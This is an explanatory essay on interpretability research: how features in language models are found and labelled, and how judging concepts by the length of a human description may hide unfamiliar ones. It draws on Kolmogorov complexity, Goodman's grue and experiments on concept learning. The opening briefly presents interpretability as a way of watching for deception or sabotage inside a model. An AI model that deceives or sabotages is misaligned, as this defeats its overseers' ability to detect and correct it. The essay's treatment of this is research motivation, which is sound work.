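# How interpretability judges abstraction by human standards, and which concepts it may miss

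## How researchers find and label concepts inside a model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model, whereas most testing looks only at the model's outputs. Much of this research is a search for concepts, which are ways of grouping cases or drawing distinctions, such as *dog*, *refusal* or *mistake in computer code*. Both people and models can use concepts. Researchers measure patterns inside the model that might correspond to concepts, call these patterns features, and try to describe each one in words. They often succeed, but when they fail, it is hard to know what the failure means. This matters for AI safety because people can only watch for deception or sabotage inside a model if they can tell which patterns to watch.

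Two features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, show the difficulty of labeling. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a study of features that are active unusually often, on more than one token in ten (a token is a word or a piece of one). The two features, numbers 7541 and 2009 at the model's twelfth layer, point in nearly opposite directions. In one passage, the first seems to track facts about a casino and the second somebody's search for a buyer. In another, the first goes with healthcare, which has no obvious connection to casino facts, and the second with a press conference.

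Yet the pair does affect what the model writes. Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text three times: once unaltered, once with its internal state pushed towards the first feature, and once with it pushed towards the second. Another language model then judged which feature's examples each continuation resembled. It answered "unclear" about 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. So the features have a fairly definite effect within a passage, but the judge mostly couldn't find a meaning that stayed the same across passages.

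The features could be noise produced by the extraction method. Sun and colleagues have decent evidence that frequently active features generally are not. When they deleted the part of the model's activations that such features occupy and ran the extraction again, almost no new ones appeared. They did this at layer 25, so it is only indirect evidence about the layer-12 pair. The features could also be a badly separated mixture of several ordinary ones, which the researchers suspect is true of some others they examined. Or they could stand for one general property, shared by casino facts and healthcare, for which people have no concept. The researchers lean towards a fourth explanation, that the pair works as a register, a slot that holds whatever the passage is currently about. This seems the most likely, since the altered continuations bring up ideas specific to the passage. If it is right,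 the features have a role anyone can understand, but their examples don't show it. However, the researchers could not rule out the unnamed general property, and they explained fewer than half of the frequently active features they found.

### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers by adding to them. These numbers are the model's activations. The list at one layer, $a$, has length $n$, typically in the thousands. It is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and researchers can ask which directions in that space are meaningful.

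Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction $\phi$, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The dot product $\phi \cdot a$ then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $a$ pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, which is called steering. In a well-known example, removing one direction makes a chat model refuse much less, and adding it makes the model refuse more. But some models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, which no single direction captures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

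Researchers first tried reading individual neurons, the single numbers that a layer computes, but found that one neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. They call this property polysemanticity. The standard explanation is superposition. A model may need far more features than it has dimensions, and the features can share dimensions because few of them are present at any moment. For example, a toy layer might have two neurons and three features, with Arabic text at $(1, 0)$, tax law at $(0, 1)$ and rabbits at $(0.7, 0.7)$. The inputs that most strongly activate the first neuron will be Arabic text and rabbits. Features overlap heavily in two dimensions, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that barely overlap.

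Evidence from a large model fits this picture. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. Of the features they checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, and the neurons they inspected by hand typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Superposition is still a hypothesis, though. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

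Calling a neuron's examples "unrelated" is a human judgment. A neuron that tracked one coherent distinction nobody had drawn would look, to a person reading its examples, exactly like a neuron that tracked five separate things. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an early attempt to have GPT-4 write the explanations, says that the neurons it could not explain might represent either many concepts at once or single concepts that humans do not understand or have words for. Short explanations based on examples do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

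### Starting from a human concept

Researchers find concepts in activations in two ways. In the top-down approach, they choose the concept first. They collect texts or images that show it and others that do not, run them all through the model, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two sets of activations. A common choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as $\sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, where $a$ is the vector of activations, $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it.

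Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), tries to get at that separate matter. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes when it recognizes zebras. The analyst gathers photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and trains a linear classifier on their activations at one layer. The vector $v_C$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector for the concept $C$, here stripes. For each zebra photograph $x$ the analyst then computes

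$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla g_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation that the photograph produces, $k$ is the class (zebra), and $g_k$ is the function by which the rest of the network turns an activation into a score for that class. The gradient $\nabla g_k$ gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. $S$ is therefore positive when a small step towards "striped" would make the network more inclined to answer "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which this holds:

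$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

with $X_k$ the set of zebra photographs. If $S$ is positive for 80 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.8. Since an arbitrary vector can also get a high score by luck, the analyst compares the result with the scores of random vectors.

Any flaw in the examples carries over to the score. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that the vectors for different concepts can be entangled, so that a test of one partly tests another, and that a concept's vector at one layer may have no counterpart at the next layer with the same effect. Different example sets can also yield conflicting explanations of the same output. A careful analyst can look for these faults, but can still test only for concepts they have already thought of, such as stripes.

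### Starting from the model

The bottom-up route postpones the choice. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first decides how active each dictionary item is:

$$f_i(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot a + c_i)$$

Here $f_i(a)$ is the activity of feature $i$, $e_i$ is a learned vector that picks up the feature, and $c_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature stays off until its match with $a$ is good enough. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

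$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(a)\, d_i$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction, $b$ is a learned constant vector, $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_a\left[\, \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(a)\, \|d_i\|_2 \,\right]$$

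$\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over a large stock of activations, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge on every active feature, in proportion to how much it contributes, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Templeton and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$, so a feature that contributes a vector of length 2 costs 10, and using it pays only if it cuts the squared error by more than that. (The factor $\|d_i\|_2$ closes a loophole: without it the SAE could shrink every $f_i$, lengthen every $d_i$ to compensate, and escape the charge.)

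Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, so a concept's absence from the dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The loss has no term that refers to people. They become involved afterwards, when someone has to say what a feature such as number 1,013,764 represents. Templeton and colleagues noticed that this feature fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It fired on division by zero as well. When they forced it to a high value on correct code, the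 model produced an error message for a nonexistent error. They labelled the feature "code error", and the case is convincing. But labelling makes a bottom-up procedure top-down, since at every step someone tested the feature against a human category they already had in mind (typos, Python bugs, bugs in general).

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so a language model does it. The model compares texts that strongly activate a feature with texts that don't, and describes what the first group shares. The description is then scored by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish probing and steering, where concepts are inputs, from discovery with an SAE, where they are outputs. They use this distinction to explain SAEs' mixed record. On 113 detection tasks where the concept was known in advance, classifiers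 built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on activations. Peng and colleagues argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts the researcher could not have specified. They count even a familiar idea like surprise as unknown if nobody had guessed that it predicts which headlines people click. In practice they identify a concept by its description in natural language, so a feature that cannot be described does not yield a concept.

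The field's definitions have the same inconsistency. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and they add that concepts without one remain underexplored. A page later, they use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a *human-interpretable* concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises a related practical problem. If many features match human concepts and some are uninterpretable, researchers need to know how the two kinds interact before trusting an account built from the interpretable ones.

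Researchers can also rank features by their effect on behaviour instead of relying on labels. Readability is a poor guide to this effect. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared many SAEs and found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered the model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A large steering effect shows that the model is sensitive to the edit, but the model may still make little use of the feature in ordinary operation. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examined a feature that supposedly marks names the model does not recognize. Forcing it to a very high value raised the rate at which the model declined to answer for lack of knowledge from 33% to 79%, but moving it to the top of its natural range changed very little. Before calling an unexplained feature a concept the model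 uses, researchers should show that it affects behaviour at values it reaches naturally.

### Concept mismatch

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) warns of concept mismatch between AI and humans: nothing in training guarantees that a language model will rely on features or ways of reasoning that translate well into human concepts. Anwar and colleagues expect the mismatch to be greatest where AI systems outperform people. They cite AlphaZero, a chess program in which researchers found concepts absent from human games. They therefore object to top-down methods like TCAV, because researchers using them must start with a hypothesis about which concept to look for and may never identify one that nobody thought of.

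Anwar and colleagues recommend bottom-up discovery instead, which is surely the right way to search for concepts. The problems with labelling are harder to fix. They say that concept mismatch may cause both human and automated labellers to fail, and they call for research into why some features are hard to interpret, whether because of superposition, mismatch or something else. The Gemma pair raised the same question a year later.

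Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, draw the stronger conclusion that the published record cannot serve as an unbiased census of what models represent, because researchers usually judge even unsupervised methods by whether their results can be given a readable label. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the reading of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A labeller would settle for "violated expectation", though the model might be drawing a finer distinction. The feature is hypothetical, and the argument does not show that any model contains one like it. Models learn mostly from human writing, so their concepts could be as familiar as the published findings suggest. But the argument does show that those findings cannot settle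 the question, because familiarity is part of how researchers decide what counts as a finding.

That test requires a description that is short enough to be useful and draws on background knowledge the describer and listener already share. It also requires a person, or a language model standing in for one, to recognize what the examples have in common.

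## Abstraction measured by the length of a human description

Templeton and colleagues' two-word label "code error" covers bugs that look quite different from one another. This suggests a way to measure abstraction: a concept is abstract if a short description covers cases that have little in common on the surface.

To make this exact, treat a concept $C$ as a rule that answers yes or no for each case $x$, such as a picture or a passage of text. Give a person $h$ a description $d$ in words, show them new cases, and write $h(d,x)$ for their answer about $x$. The human description length of $C$ for this person is

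$$L_h(C) = \min\{\, |d| \;:\; \Pr\nolimits_x[\,h(d,x) \neq C(x)\,] \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $|d|$ is the length of the description, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate one is willing to tolerate (say 5%), and the probability runs over whatever stock of cases matters. If no description gets the person below that error rate, the length is infinite.

The result depends on the set of cases and on $\varepsilon$. "Code error" may be a good enough description if all the cases are Python programs. If some are misspelled English prose, the listener also needs to be told that spelling mistakes outside code don't count.

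Nobody has proved anything about $L_h$, and interpretability researchers don't use the formula. It only makes explicit what they do when they keep a feature with a short, clear label and give up on one that would take a page to describe. The theorems about description length concern computer programs. Some published proposals apply the idea to human learning and to pictures, with some evidence to support them.

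### The same concept in pixels and in words

$L_h$ is different from $L_{\text{raw}}$, the length of the shortest rule for the same concept that mentions only raw inputs, meaning pixel values for images or tokens for text. The concept "dog" takes one word in English, but a rule that separated dogs from wolves, cats and household objects using the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture would be enormous. The working rules we have of this kind are trained image classifiers, which typically contain millions of parameters.

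| Concept | Length in raw inputs | Length in words, for an English speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The first token is "the" | short | short |
| Dog | long | short |
| An abstract concept nobody has yet | long | long |
| 5,000 pictures chosen by lottery | long | long |

(Hardly anything is short in raw inputs and long in words, since one can always read the raw rule aloud, provided the listener is able to follow it.)

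The gap $L_{\text{raw}} - L_h$ is a measure of abstraction that misses abstract concepts nobody has yet. It is huge for *dog* and close to zero for the first token, but it is also small for these concepts because they have no short description in words. So the gap can't distinguish such a concept from a set of pictures with nothing in common, and a neuron's examples can't either.

Raw length is no better, because most of it has nothing to do with concepts. *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2024) compares two pictures of the same ink print on different pieces of paper. The pictures are 97.1% different by a standard measure based on how much one file helps to compress the other, because the texture of the paper takes up nearly all the bits.

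### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

One could hope for a length that depends on nobody's vocabulary. The best-known attempt is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin worked out independently in the 1960s. The complexity of a string $x$ relative to a machine $U$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

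We can apply this to a concept by going through a fixed list of cases and writing 1 for each case the concept covers and 0 for each one it doesn't. A short program can produce a string that alternates between 0 and 1. It can also produce the binary digits of π, although a person would take them for noise.

The definition still mentions a machine. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. If $U$ is a suitable universal machine, one that can imitate any other, then for every machine $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that for all strings $x$

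$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) give a short proof in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* They number all the machines and build $U$ so that when a program starts with $e$ zeros and a one, $U$ simulates machine number $e$ on the rest of the program. If $V$ is machine number $e$, adding those $e + 1$ digits to the front of any program for $V$ turns it into a program for $U$. So $c = e + 1$, regardless of the length of $x$. For ordinary programming languages, $c$ is roughly the length of an interpreter, a program written in one language that runs programs written in the other.

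The choice of language still matters for short strings, where $c$ can be larger than all the other terms combined. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that $c$ can be arbitrarily large in practice. The theorem is useful when $x$ is long enough to make $c$ negligible, which is how the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) present it for LISP and Python. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report that Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and thought this good enough to define the complexity of *War and Peace*. Hundreds of bits are negligible for a novel that runs to millions, but not for a single concept, which may take about twenty.

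Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, call this dependence a fundamental problem for short sequences and point out that for any sequence, some machine makes its complexity minimal. They therefore choose a machine that resembles a person. Their small language for sequences of 0s and 1s has operations such as printing and repeating, and they deliberately made it too weak to detect the digits of π. When people tried to produce random sequences, the results were less complex in this language than sequences from a computer's random-number generator. A version of the language fitted to one person's earlier sequences also predicted that person's later ones better than a version fitted to the average. At least for binary sequences, this supports the subscript in $L_h$, since description length may differ from person to person.

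### What one concept costs in bits

Suppose a person knows 16,384 words. Since $16{,}384 = 2^{14}$, fourteen yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them, so each word takes 14 bits to specify. A 300-word explanation is then $300 \times 14 = 4{,}200$ bits long.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has produced a dictionary of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ features. Naming any feature takes 20 bits, whether it stands for dogs or for something nobody has ever thought about. (Naming one of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would take about 25.) Describing the familiar concept in words takes 14 bits and the unfamiliar one 4,200, but in the dictionary both take 20. A constant of a few hundred bits would be negligible next to the length of *War and Peace*, but it is more than ten times the 20 bits needed to name a feature.

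For a person, the constant is something like a lesson in the other vocabulary. Someone who hears the 300-word explanation once and learns a new word for it needs only about 14 bits for each later use. Over a thousand uses, the average is 18.2 bits per use, including the lesson. People seem to make this kind of trade. *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure* (2022) examined how people describe the parts of 2,000 computer-generated objects, and found that they favour a small vocabulary that still allows concise descriptions. If that holds more widely, a missing word mostly shows that people haven't needed the concept often enough to make a word worth learning. A model that predicts text all day could still use that concept constantly.

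These figures are crude. Counting every word as 14 bits ignores that some words are much easier to predict than others. More seriously, neither figure includes the information in the dictionary itself. Each entry in the machine's dictionary is a direction made up of thousands of numbers, and a person's grasp of the word "dog" rests on years of seeing dogs, so 14 bits are enough only because the listener already knows so much. A short code is not evidence that a feature means anything, because naming an entry that the autoencoder had fitted to pure noise would also take 20 bits.

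### Grue, and whether some properties are natural in themselves

Differences in vocabulary cause problems even for concepts as simple as colours, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s with the invented word *grue*. For some future time $t$, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after $t$.

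The length of a concept's definition depends on which words a language treats as basic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains. In English, grue seems more complicated than *green* because its definition mentions a time $t$. But let *bleen* mean blue if examined before $t$, otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would define green as "grue if examined before $t$, otherwise bleen". That definition is exactly as long as the English definition of grue, and it also mentions $t$. Each speaker finds the other's concept complicated, and nothing in the form of the two languages settles who is right.

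Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People should prefer "green" to "grue" because they have used "green", or words that cover the same things, in many more past predictions. This is a believable account of how people choose, but as a standard for a machine's concepts it only tests how familiar they are to us. A system with a different history of predictions would have different entrenched concepts, and Goodman's rule gives no reason to think ours are better.

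David Lewis wanted a vocabulary that did not depend on anyone's habits. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he takes the laws of nature to be the regularities in the system of truths that best balances simplicity against information. He shows that simplicity is worthless as a criterion if a theory may use any predicate. For any theory $S$, however messy, we can define a predicate $F$ that applies to everything in worlds where $S$ is true and to nothing in any other world. The whole theory then shrinks to one axiom, "everything is $F$". Lewis therefore requires the basic vocabulary to refer only to perfectly natural properties, the ones that mark the fundamental similarities and differences among things, and green comes closer to this standard than grue.

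Lewis later used the same idea to rank all other properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* entry explains. On his ranking, one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This is also a description length, but in a language fixed by the structure of the world. If Lewis is right, an unfamiliar concept can be better than a familiar one. His example is quark colour, which is unrelated to visible colour. Physicists have an excellent reason to accept such a property if they can find no satisfactory laws without it. Quark colour would have needed a very long human description before physicists had a word for it.

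Theodore Sider objected that the ranking may not work where people most need it. Green and grue might both require infinitely long definitions in the terms of fundamental physics, so they would tie. Other philosophers doubt that naturalness exists and suspect that Lewis has projected human interests onto the world. Interpretability researchers also have a more practical problem, because nobody has the list of perfectly natural properties. Even with the list, *refusal* or *code error* would be so far from physics that nobody could write out the definitions and compare them. Lewis gives a reason to think that familiarity and quality are different things, but he doesn't give researchers a measure they could calculate.

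A more recent reply, *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025), doesn't need the list. Scorzato restates the problem by noting that any theory can be written as $\Xi = 0$ if the new symbol $\Xi$ is defined suitably. He answers that a theory must also specify what people can measure directly, and that one direct measurement always gives a single connected range, such as 20 ± 1 °C. Suppose a gemologist measures an emerald's colour very close to time $t$, and the clock is slightly unreliable. The result is one small range in terms of green and blue, but two separate ranges in terms of grue and bleen, because the gemologist can't tell whether the measurement came before or after $t$. Grue therefore has to be worked out from a colour reading and a clock reading rather than measured directly.

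This seems like progress, since the reason for preferring green no longer depends on which words people happen to have. But it doesn't single out one vocabulary, because Scorzato accepts some freedom in the choice of basic measurements. A language model also receives tokens, not wavelengths, so it isn't clear that the same concepts would count as basic for the model and for us.

### Feldman's measure: one literal or ten

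When concepts involve only a few attributes, one can calculate exactly how vocabulary affects description length. Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* studied concepts defined over a few yes-or-no attributes. The Boolean complexity of such a concept is the number of literals (mentions of an attribute or its negation) in the shortest formula for it that uses only *and*, *or* and *not*.

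Take three attributes $a$, $b$ and $c$. Write $a'$ for "not $a$", put letters side by side for "and", and use + for "or". The concept "$a$ holds" has the formula $a$ and costs 1. The concept "an odd number of the three hold" needs

$$a(bc + b'c') + a'(bc' + b'c)$$

which has 10 literals. (Feldman prints the formula for an even number, which is the same length.) If $a$ holds, then $b$ and $c$ must both hold or both fail, and if $a$ fails, exactly one of them must hold.

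Now suppose the basic attributes are $p$, $b$ and $c$, where $p$ means "an odd number of $a$, $b$ and $c$ hold". The shortest formula for oddness is then just $p$, which has length 1. But $a$ holds exactly when an odd number of $p$, $b$ and $c$ hold, so its shortest formula now has length 10. Both vocabularies describe the same eight possible objects equally well, so, as with grue, which concept counts as simple depends on the choice of basic attributes.

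Even so, Feldman's measure predicted how hard people find concepts to learn. In experiments published in 2000, subjects saw pictures of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in features such as size, shape and shading. They had 10 to 20 seconds to study all the members and non-members of an invented species, and then classified every amoeba from memory. Feldman tested 41 types of concept on 215 people, and performance fell steadily as Boolean complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group was called the species. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance ($R^2 = 0.50$).

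Feldman makes a stronger claim about six types of concept that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied in 1961, each with three attributes and four members. People find the first type easiest and the second next. The third, fourth and fifth are about equally hard, and the sixth, the odd-or-even concept, is hardest. Feldman's complexities are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match that order perfectly. But Feldman found the formulas with heuristic methods, and some are not the shortest. For the third type Feldman gives $a'(bc)' + ab'c$, which has 6 literals, although $a'c' + b'c$ describes the same four objects with 4. The fourth type can be written with 5, as $a'(b' + c') + b'c'$. With these corrections, the fit is no longer perfect, because the third type is only as complex as the second even though people find it harder. The general trend over 41 types probably still holds.

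The odd-or-even concept also shows that learning from examples differs from following a description. English has the words "odd" and "even", so an experimenter could have explained it in one short sentence. The subjects had to find the rule in the pictures instead, and it was the hardest of the six to learn that way. Boolean complexity is therefore closer to a measure of how hard a pattern is to find without an explanation than to a measure of $L_h$.

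Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, suggested that Boolean complexity measures the "naturalness" of a concept, but noted that Feldman had established the result only in a restricted domain. Naturalness here means ease for human learners, which is almost the opposite of what Lewis meant by the word. Feldman described Boolean complexity as an essentially universal measure, which is hard to reconcile with the example of $p$. More likely, the measure succeeded because Feldman built the formulas from attributes that the subjects could see at a glance.

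Fass and Feldman, in *Categorization Under Complexity*, are more open about this dependence, and say in a footnote that the choice of language is an important determinant of a description's length. They extended the approach to features that vary continuously, using a video game in which 14 players had to tell enemy spaceships from allied ones by two measurements of their shape. Each of the 12 concepts covered four squares of a four-by-four grid, and the researchers described it in a language of rectangles. A two-by-two block takes $\log_2 90 \approx 6.5$ bits in this language, since it is one of ten kinds of rectangle and can sit in nine places. A full description also has to say which squares inside the rectangles belong to the concept, and the totals ran from about 8 to 28 bits. Players tended to do worse on concepts with longer descriptions ($R^2 = 0.38$). A diagonal line had one of the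 longest descriptions, at 27.3 bits, but only because the language had no symbol for diagonals.

Language models also learn simple concepts more easily. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) gave several models labelled examples of invented number words such as "bnik", and found that they did better when the concept had a shorter formula in a simple language of logic and arithmetic. This is some evidence that the same concepts are easy for models and people. It is weak evidence about unfamiliar concepts, because the researchers chose the language and tested only concepts it could express.

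### Telling pictures apart by their captions

Nobody can write out formulas for ordinary photographs, so Achille and colleagues use captions. Their idea is that two pictures are conceptually similar if it takes a long caption to tell them apart. Given a budget $C$, they look for the caption $h$ that best describes a picture $x$:

$$h_x^*(C) = \arg\min_h\; -\log p(x \mid h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\log p_{\text{code}}(h) \le C$$

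Here $p(x \mid h)$ is the probability of the picture given the caption, so the first expression is small when the caption fits well. The second is the caption's length in a code that gives shorter codewords to more probable sentences. The researchers then exchange the captions and measure how much worse each one fits the other picture. Writing $\ell(x \mid h)$ for $-\log p(x \mid h)$, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the best captions of pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$ within the budget, the distance is

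$$d(C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(x_1 \mid h_2) - \ell(x_1 \mid h_1) + \ell(x_2 \mid h_1) - \ell(x_2 \mid h_2)\big]$$

The full method averages over many captions instead of choosing one. The researchers' example compares a small red Fiat with a red Ferrari. With a tiny budget, "a red car" is the best caption for both, and the distance is zero. At a budget of 36, the best captions are "Red Fiat 500 car" and "A Ferrari", while the best caption for both at once is "Italian car brand", which fits each of them less well. The researchers add up the distance over all budgets up to a fairly small limit to get a single number.

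Achille and colleagues also explain why they restrict descriptions to English instead of using programs, as Kolmogorov did. They sketch a proof that if the descriptions are expressive enough, every picture has the same structure and the distance between any two is zero. This is because a rich enough language contains the instruction "search through all descriptions and use the one that works best", which is an optimal description of every picture and so can't be used to distinguish between them. A useful notion of structure therefore requires a restricted language, but the theorem doesn't determine which restriction to use. They chose English because they wanted to match human judgments.

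The method's similarity scores match human judgments fairly well. On a benchmark where people had rated the similarity of pairs of images from 0 to 5, its rank correlation with the ratings was 81.44 out of 100. CLIP, a widely used model that represents images and text in a common space, scored 72.08. An earlier method that also compares images through their captions, but has no adjustable length budget, scored 81.47. So on images, the advantage over CLIP seems to come from comparing captions, and varying their length seems to add nothing. Varying the length helped a little on sentences, where the average score rose from 65.3 to 67.3.

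The way these scores were computed is another reason not to read them as a test of description length in English. For the illustrations, such as the two cars, the researchers calculated a caption's length from the probability that LLaMA-13B, a general language model, assigned to it. For the benchmarks, they used the captioning model's own probabilities for the two pictures being compared, because this gave better results. The scores therefore support comparing pictures through what a model would write about them, which is a looser idea than counting words.

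The choice of description also affects which pictures count as similar. Achille and colleagues compare a photograph of Notre-Dame, a painting of Notre-Dame in coloured dots, and a painting of a boat on the Seine in the same style. The two views of the cathedral are closer together when the captioning model is asked to describe content, and the two paintings are closer when it is asked to describe style. The researchers see this as an advantage because the user can choose the kind of similarity they care about, though the user must already have a name for it.

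Captions can miss similarities that people see. Achille and colleagues show two pictures that a US court found "substantially similar" in a 1987 copyright case, although it is hard to identify specific visual elements that appear in both. They acknowledge that their method cannot efficiently describe a likeness that comes from visual arrangement. In such cases, a long description in words doesn't show that a concept is unfamiliar to people.

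## What the describer already knows

The subscript in $L_h$ stands for a person, but description length depends only on what that person already knows, so it helps to give this knowledge its own symbol.

Algorithmic information theory already has a way to do this. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the conditional complexity of a string $x$ given another string $y$ as the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when the machine also receives $y$:

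$$K(x \mid y) = \min\{\, |p| : U(y, p) = x \,\}$$

The machine gets $y$ as input, so the length of $y$ doesn't count toward the length of the program. If $y$ is a copy of $x$, the program can be very short. Kolmogorov called the reduction in length, $K(x) - K(x \mid y)$, the amount of information in $y$ about $x$. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) sets out this definition.

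Let $B$ be a listener's background knowledge, and let $K(c \mid B)$ be the length of the shortest description that lets the listener pick out the concept $c$, with the same tolerance for errors as before. If people have background knowledge $B_h$, then $L_h(c) = K(c \mid B_h)$.

Some programs have their background knowledge written out. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) use inductive logic programming, in which a program receives examples of a concept, counterexamples, and a set of known rules $B$. It looks for a new rule that, together with $B$, implies all the examples and none of the counterexamples. In their toy case, the concept is a knight's move. Since $B$ already includes L-shaped moves, the program can define a knight's move in one line as an L-move. Without that entry, the new rule would have to describe the geometry.

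### A knight fork for three listeners

Suppose the cases are pictures of chess positions and the concept is "this position contains a knight fork". At 14 bits per word, as before, the number of bits needed is roughly as follows.

| Listener | Description | Words | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player | knight fork | 2 | 28 |
| Someone who knows only the rules | a knight attacks two or more enemy pieces at once | 10 | 140 |
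| Someone who has never seen a board | a horse's head, with two or more pieces of the other colour each two squares along and one across from it, or the reverse | 24 | 336 |

The second description adapts the definition of a fork from *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models. All three lengths are upper bounds, since somebody might find a shorter wording. By Kolmogorov's subtraction, the player's extra knowledge makes the description of this concept 308 bits shorter than the newcomer's.

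The two-word description works only if both people mean the same thing by "fork". Krishnan and Martens have a rule called *can_fork*, but it requires one of the attacked pieces to be the king, and it applies when the fork is still a move away. Someone who learned the word from that rule would misjudge many positions. Grünwald and Vitányi note more generally that a sender and a receiver have to agree on a code before they communicate.

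The third description lets the newcomer sort the pictures correctly, which is all that $K(c \mid B)$ requires, but the newcomer still doesn't know why chess players care about forks. Explaining this takes about another 42 words: "Two players take turns to move one piece. A piece captures an enemy piece by moving onto its square. A knight that could capture either of two pieces often wins one, because the other player can move only one of them away." The total is then 66 words, or 924 bits. The length of a description therefore also depends on what the listener needs to be able to do with it.

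### The ranking of concepts can change

Background knowledge matters mainly because it can change which of two concepts has the shorter description. It couldn't do this if each listener needed the same number of extra words for every concept. The concept "every piece is on a dark square" takes seven words, or 98 bits, for all three listeners. The fork is shorter than that for the player, at 28 bits, but longer for the other two, at 140 and 336 bits.

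The same can happen with the gap $L_{\text{raw}} - L_h$, the measure of abstraction from the previous section. The raw lengths don't depend on the listener. Let $D$ be how many more bits the fork's rule takes in pixels than the dark-square rule does. Then the fork's gap is larger than the dark-square gap by $D + 70$ for the player and by $D - 238$ for the newcomer. If $D$ is between $-70$ and 238, the two people disagree about which concept is more abstract. If $D$ is larger, they agree that the fork is more abstract but disagree about how much more.

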